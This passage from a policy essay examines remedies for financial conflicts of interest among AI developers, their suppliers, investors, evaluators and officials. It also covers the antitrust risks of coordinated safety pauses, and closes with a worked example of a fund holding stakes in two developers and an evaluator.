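The law professors Edward Rock and Daniel Rubinfeld thought the evidence of harm too weak for a cap and instead proposed legal protection for investors that own less than 15% of a company, have no board seat and limit themselves to ordinary shareholder business. Other critics worried that smaller stakes would give investors less reason to supervise managers. This concern matters less at companies where founders can outvote all other shareholders. A bigger problem in AI is how to define the industry. If it includes Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the cap would affect some of the largest holdings of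 ordinary pension funds.

### Non-voting shares and firewalls

Anthropic already issues non-voting shares to its suppliers. Such shares keep an investor from electing directors but don't change the investor's profit motive. They also leave more power with founders, whom shareholders then can't remove for managing the company badly.

A firewall at a cloud company would separate the staff who serve a developer from those who build competing models. Vaithyanathan points out that a supplier can learn about a developer's plans and usage through ordinary billing, so the firewall would have to cover billing records as well as board papers. It would also slow joint work on chips. The strongest objection is that the chief executive runs both sides. An outside auditor could check who opened which files, but not whether the chief executive had the developer's information in mind when setting a price.

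### Banning suppliers from investing

Vaithyanathan describes proposals to stop chip designers from investing in AI developers and to bar cloud providers from competing in foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. The first proposal would make Nvidia sell its stake in OpenAI. If the 4% estimate is right, that stake is worth about $34 billion at the valuation from the 2026 funding round. The second proposal would force Google to choose between its cloud business and Gemini, or to split them.

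These bans would remove the suppliers' profit motive but not their leverage, since Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon more than $230 billion under its computing contracts. Separating Gemini from Google's cloud could weaken one of Anthropic's strongest competitors. A ban on new investments would most hurt small laboratories with few other sources of money.

Regulators can instead police how suppliers behave. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants. A similar order could stop a cloud company from putting a rival developer's orders last. Vaithyanathan objects that such action comes only after developers have become dependent.

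### Reviewing stakes together

A cumulative review would consider all of an investor's stakes and supply contracts together. It could cover any investor with at least 1% of two frontier developers, or with 10% of one and a large contract to supply it. Amazon would meet both tests, Google and Microsoft would meet the second, and small venture funds would meet neither.

The aim, Vaithyanathan argues, is to act before a developer becomes dependent, but acting that early could also catch ordinary investments. A fixed threshold would also encourage investors to stay just below it. Nvidia's known stake in Anthropic, for example, is at least 0.91%. Regulators would therefore need some power to call in unusual cases for review, as Brazil's regulators can, which would leave investors unsure whether their deals would be reviewed.

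### Directors, observers and advisers

Congress could amend Section 8 to treat board observers as directors and an investment firm as one person, even when it sends different partners to different boards. American agencies already argue that the law can cover both in some circumstances. The change would remove one way for confidential information to pass between competitors and, where partners have board seats, for one firm to influence votes on both boards. The burden would fall mainly on young companies, which would find it harder to get experienced directors, so the new rule could apply only to companies above a certain value.

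Advisers are harder to regulate because a ban on advising two competitors would also apply to law firms, banks and consultants, which have no vote in either company. A less burdensome rule would require advisers to tell each developer that they also advise the other. Neither developer would have to object, so large advisory contracts could also be reported to the competition authority.

Even a wider Section 8 would miss directors whose companies are customers of the developer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, notes that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. OpenAI's board decides for itself whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence. A published test for that decision would be an improvement and would take little effort.

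### Rules for officials

Making officials sell their shares is the most complete remedy for a financial conflict. Congress could make selling cheaper for temporary advisers by giving them the tax relief that full-time officials get.

A blind trust places an official's shares with a trustee who doesn't tell the official what happens to them. This works for listed shares, which the trustee can quickly replace, but it works badly for stakes in private companies, because the official knows what went into the trust and the trustee may be unable to sell them.

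Publishing an official's recusals would show which decisions the official had stayed out of. Publishing them along with a rough value for each remaining investment would address much of the criticism of David Sacks's waivers, at almost no public expense. But recusal suits officials with one or two conflicts, and an AI adviser with hundreds of investments in the field would have to step aside from most of the job.

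Waiting periods for new officials reduce loyalty to a former employer. President Biden's appointees, for example, had to stay out of matters involving a recent employer for two years. A waiting period after leaving office reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but it may put off good candidates. The research on securities lawyers also suggests that hopes of a private job can make officials tougher. A government could pay people while they wait, which would cost up to £145,000 a year for a specialist at Britain's AI Security Institute. A narrower rule would bar officials only from joining a developer whose model they had recently assessed.

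### Who pays and picks the evaluators

Under pooled funding, every developer would pay into a central fund, and an independent body would assign evaluators at random. The trial in Gujarat combined these changes with repeat checks and greatly reduced false reports. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to use a similar system for some credit ratings, but the final law ordered a study instead.

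The cost is affordable, since a 0.1% charge on Anthropic's public offering would have raised about $93 million, more than the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August.

The supply of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. A purely random draw could send a specialist in AI deception to test for biological risks. The body could draw lots within each speciality and exclude anyone with a tie to the developer, but some specialities might then have only one candidate. Each extra evaluator with access to unreleased models also adds a security risk.

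### Sharing profits to slow a race

Suppose three laboratories each pay 30% of their profits into a pool and split it equally. Each then receives 80 cents of every dollar it earns and 10 cents of every dollar a rival earns, so a rival's profit has a weight of 0.125 relative to its own. In the earlier extension of Gan's model, a weight of 0.2 slowed the race about as much as removing one laboratory. To reach that weight, the laboratories would have to pool about 43% of their profits.

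A profit pool affects founders as well as outside investors, because the money comes from the company itself. But it gives each laboratory less reason to cut prices or improve its products, and American courts have treated similar arrangements as illegal. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had fixed prices and pooled their profits. Congress passed an exemption for newspapers the next year.

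A developer could instead promise to give the public part of any enormous profit, as O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). If all three laboratories in Gan's example promised to give away half of the prize for leadership, they would accept another month's delay if it reduced risk by about 5.8%, compared with 8.3% without the promise. Each laboratory could make the promise alone, which avoids most of the legal risk.

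The OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release, but it will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could lead the foundation to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

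The promise still seems to stand. As of April, the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). During the 2025 restructuring, the California Attorney General (2025) required the new company to publish the Charter. The company must also use its principles to carry out OpenAI's mission (Delaware News, 2025).

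It is less clear whether anyone could enforce the promise. Not For Private Gain says that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) leaves the promise out and expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects. Euronews (2026) also compared the two documents. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm its commitment and explain how it would carry it out.

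The wording leaves OpenAI to judge which projects are safe and how close they are to AGI. Its contracts with Microsoft show how hard AGI is to define. Under earlier terms, Microsoft would have lost some of its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. According to Willison's history, AGI at one point meant systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit, and later an expert panel was to verify that OpenAI had reached it. The companies appear to have dropped the clause in April 2026.

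Keeping the promise might also be illegal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but if a rival agreed to accept its help, a court might treat this as an agreement between competitors to reduce output.

### Stakes compared with safety agreements

A stake in a rival is a blunt way to encourage caution because it weakens all competition, including on price and safety.

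Developers can limit an agreement to the conduct that causes the danger. They could promise to run the same safety tests, or to delay a release until their security meets a set standard, and still compete on price. Outsiders can check whether a test took place much more easily than whether a shareholding made a manager more careful. The shareholder can also sell at any time.

But agreements between competitors carry a legal risk that most investment stakes don't. American courts usually treat price fixing, market sharing and limits on output as illegal per se, without considering whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

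Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. But courts make exceptions for unfamiliar arrangements, and for industries such as college sport that can't exist without some cooperation, so the outcome for AI is uncertain.

Felstead assesses four versions of a plan by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

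| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause if anyone's model fails | High, as a likely limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer promises the same auditor to pause when told of any failure | Uncertain, though objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | The law orders the pause | None |

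The risk is now real. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported on 12 September that Altman had suggested a joint plan might be coming. Three days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) described the three rivals working together.

Users in Florida and California soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that the suit alleges possible harm to paying subscribers. The users will have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements are not enough to prove one. Anthropic's later training delay would be lawful if the company decided on it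 alone.

### Narrow protection for safety cooperation

Four kinds of protection would stop short of a general exemption:

- A 1993 law already makes courts apply the rule of reason to joint research, and developers that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law doesn't cover limits on output. Felstead suggests adding an exception for short pauses that respond to a specific danger.
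- Since 2015, companies have had an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a July 2026 bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would do the same for AI developers.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Guidelines are quick to issue, but they don't stop private lawsuits.
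- A developer can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned project. The department may decline to answer, and a favourable reply doesn't bind it later.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests of each other's public models support that view, though the tests didn't delay a release.

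AI companies have asked for much more, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. By November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a slowdown needed special protection at all.

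Their suspicion of a joint slowdown is reasonable, because a slowdown would let the leading companies spend less while protecting their position. They have less reason to suspect an exchange of information about threats, which doesn't require anyone to hold back a product.

The hardest case is an agreement that limits capabilities and nothing else. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while praising competition for preventing "a concentration of power". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would agree on the limits and need safeguards before each increase in capability. If the companies set the limits themselves, they would probably need an exemption from competition law. A law could impose the same limits without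 an exemption, and would also bind developers that refused to sign the agreement.

### One fund, two developers and an evaluator

Suppose a fund owns 2% of developer A and 2% of developer B. Each developer is worth $1 trillion and makes up 30% of the industry. One of the fund's partners is a director of A, and another is an observer at B. The fund also owns 10% of a $500 million evaluator that tests both developers' models.

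Suppose a fund owns 2% of each of two developers, A and B, and a $50 million stake in their evaluator. If a harsh report moves $10 billion of value from A to B, the fund breaks even. But if the report makes customers distrust both developers and each loses $10 billion, the fund loses $400 million, eight times the value of its stake in the evaluator. The fund therefore has little reason to favour either developer, but a strong reason to want lenient reports on both.

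| Rule | What the fund must do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Disclose its three stakes and two board roles | All the incentives |
| 1% industry cap | Sell about $3.3 billion of each developer, or all of one | Smaller stakes in both, or a preference for one |
| Non-voting shares | Give up its shareholder votes | The profit motive, and any separate right to a board seat |
| Wider Section 8 | Give up a board role at A or B | The profit motive |
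| Firewall at the evaluator | Stop seeing unpublished results | The interest in lenient reports |
| Ban on owning part of an evaluator | Sell its $50 million stake | The ties between A and B |

The order of these rules matters. If the fund met the cap by selling all its shares in B, it would no longer have a reason to soften competition between the developers. But the fund also owns part of the evaluator, and it would now gain $200 million from a report that moved $10 billion in value from B to A. The cap would therefore give it a reason to want harsh reports on B and lenient ones on A.

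The fund should therefore sell its stake in the evaluator first. The stake is worth only $50 million, and selling it takes no capital away from either developer. Selling would matter even more if A and B promised to pause whenever the evaluator found a dangerous ability in either company's model, because a single report could then stop both.
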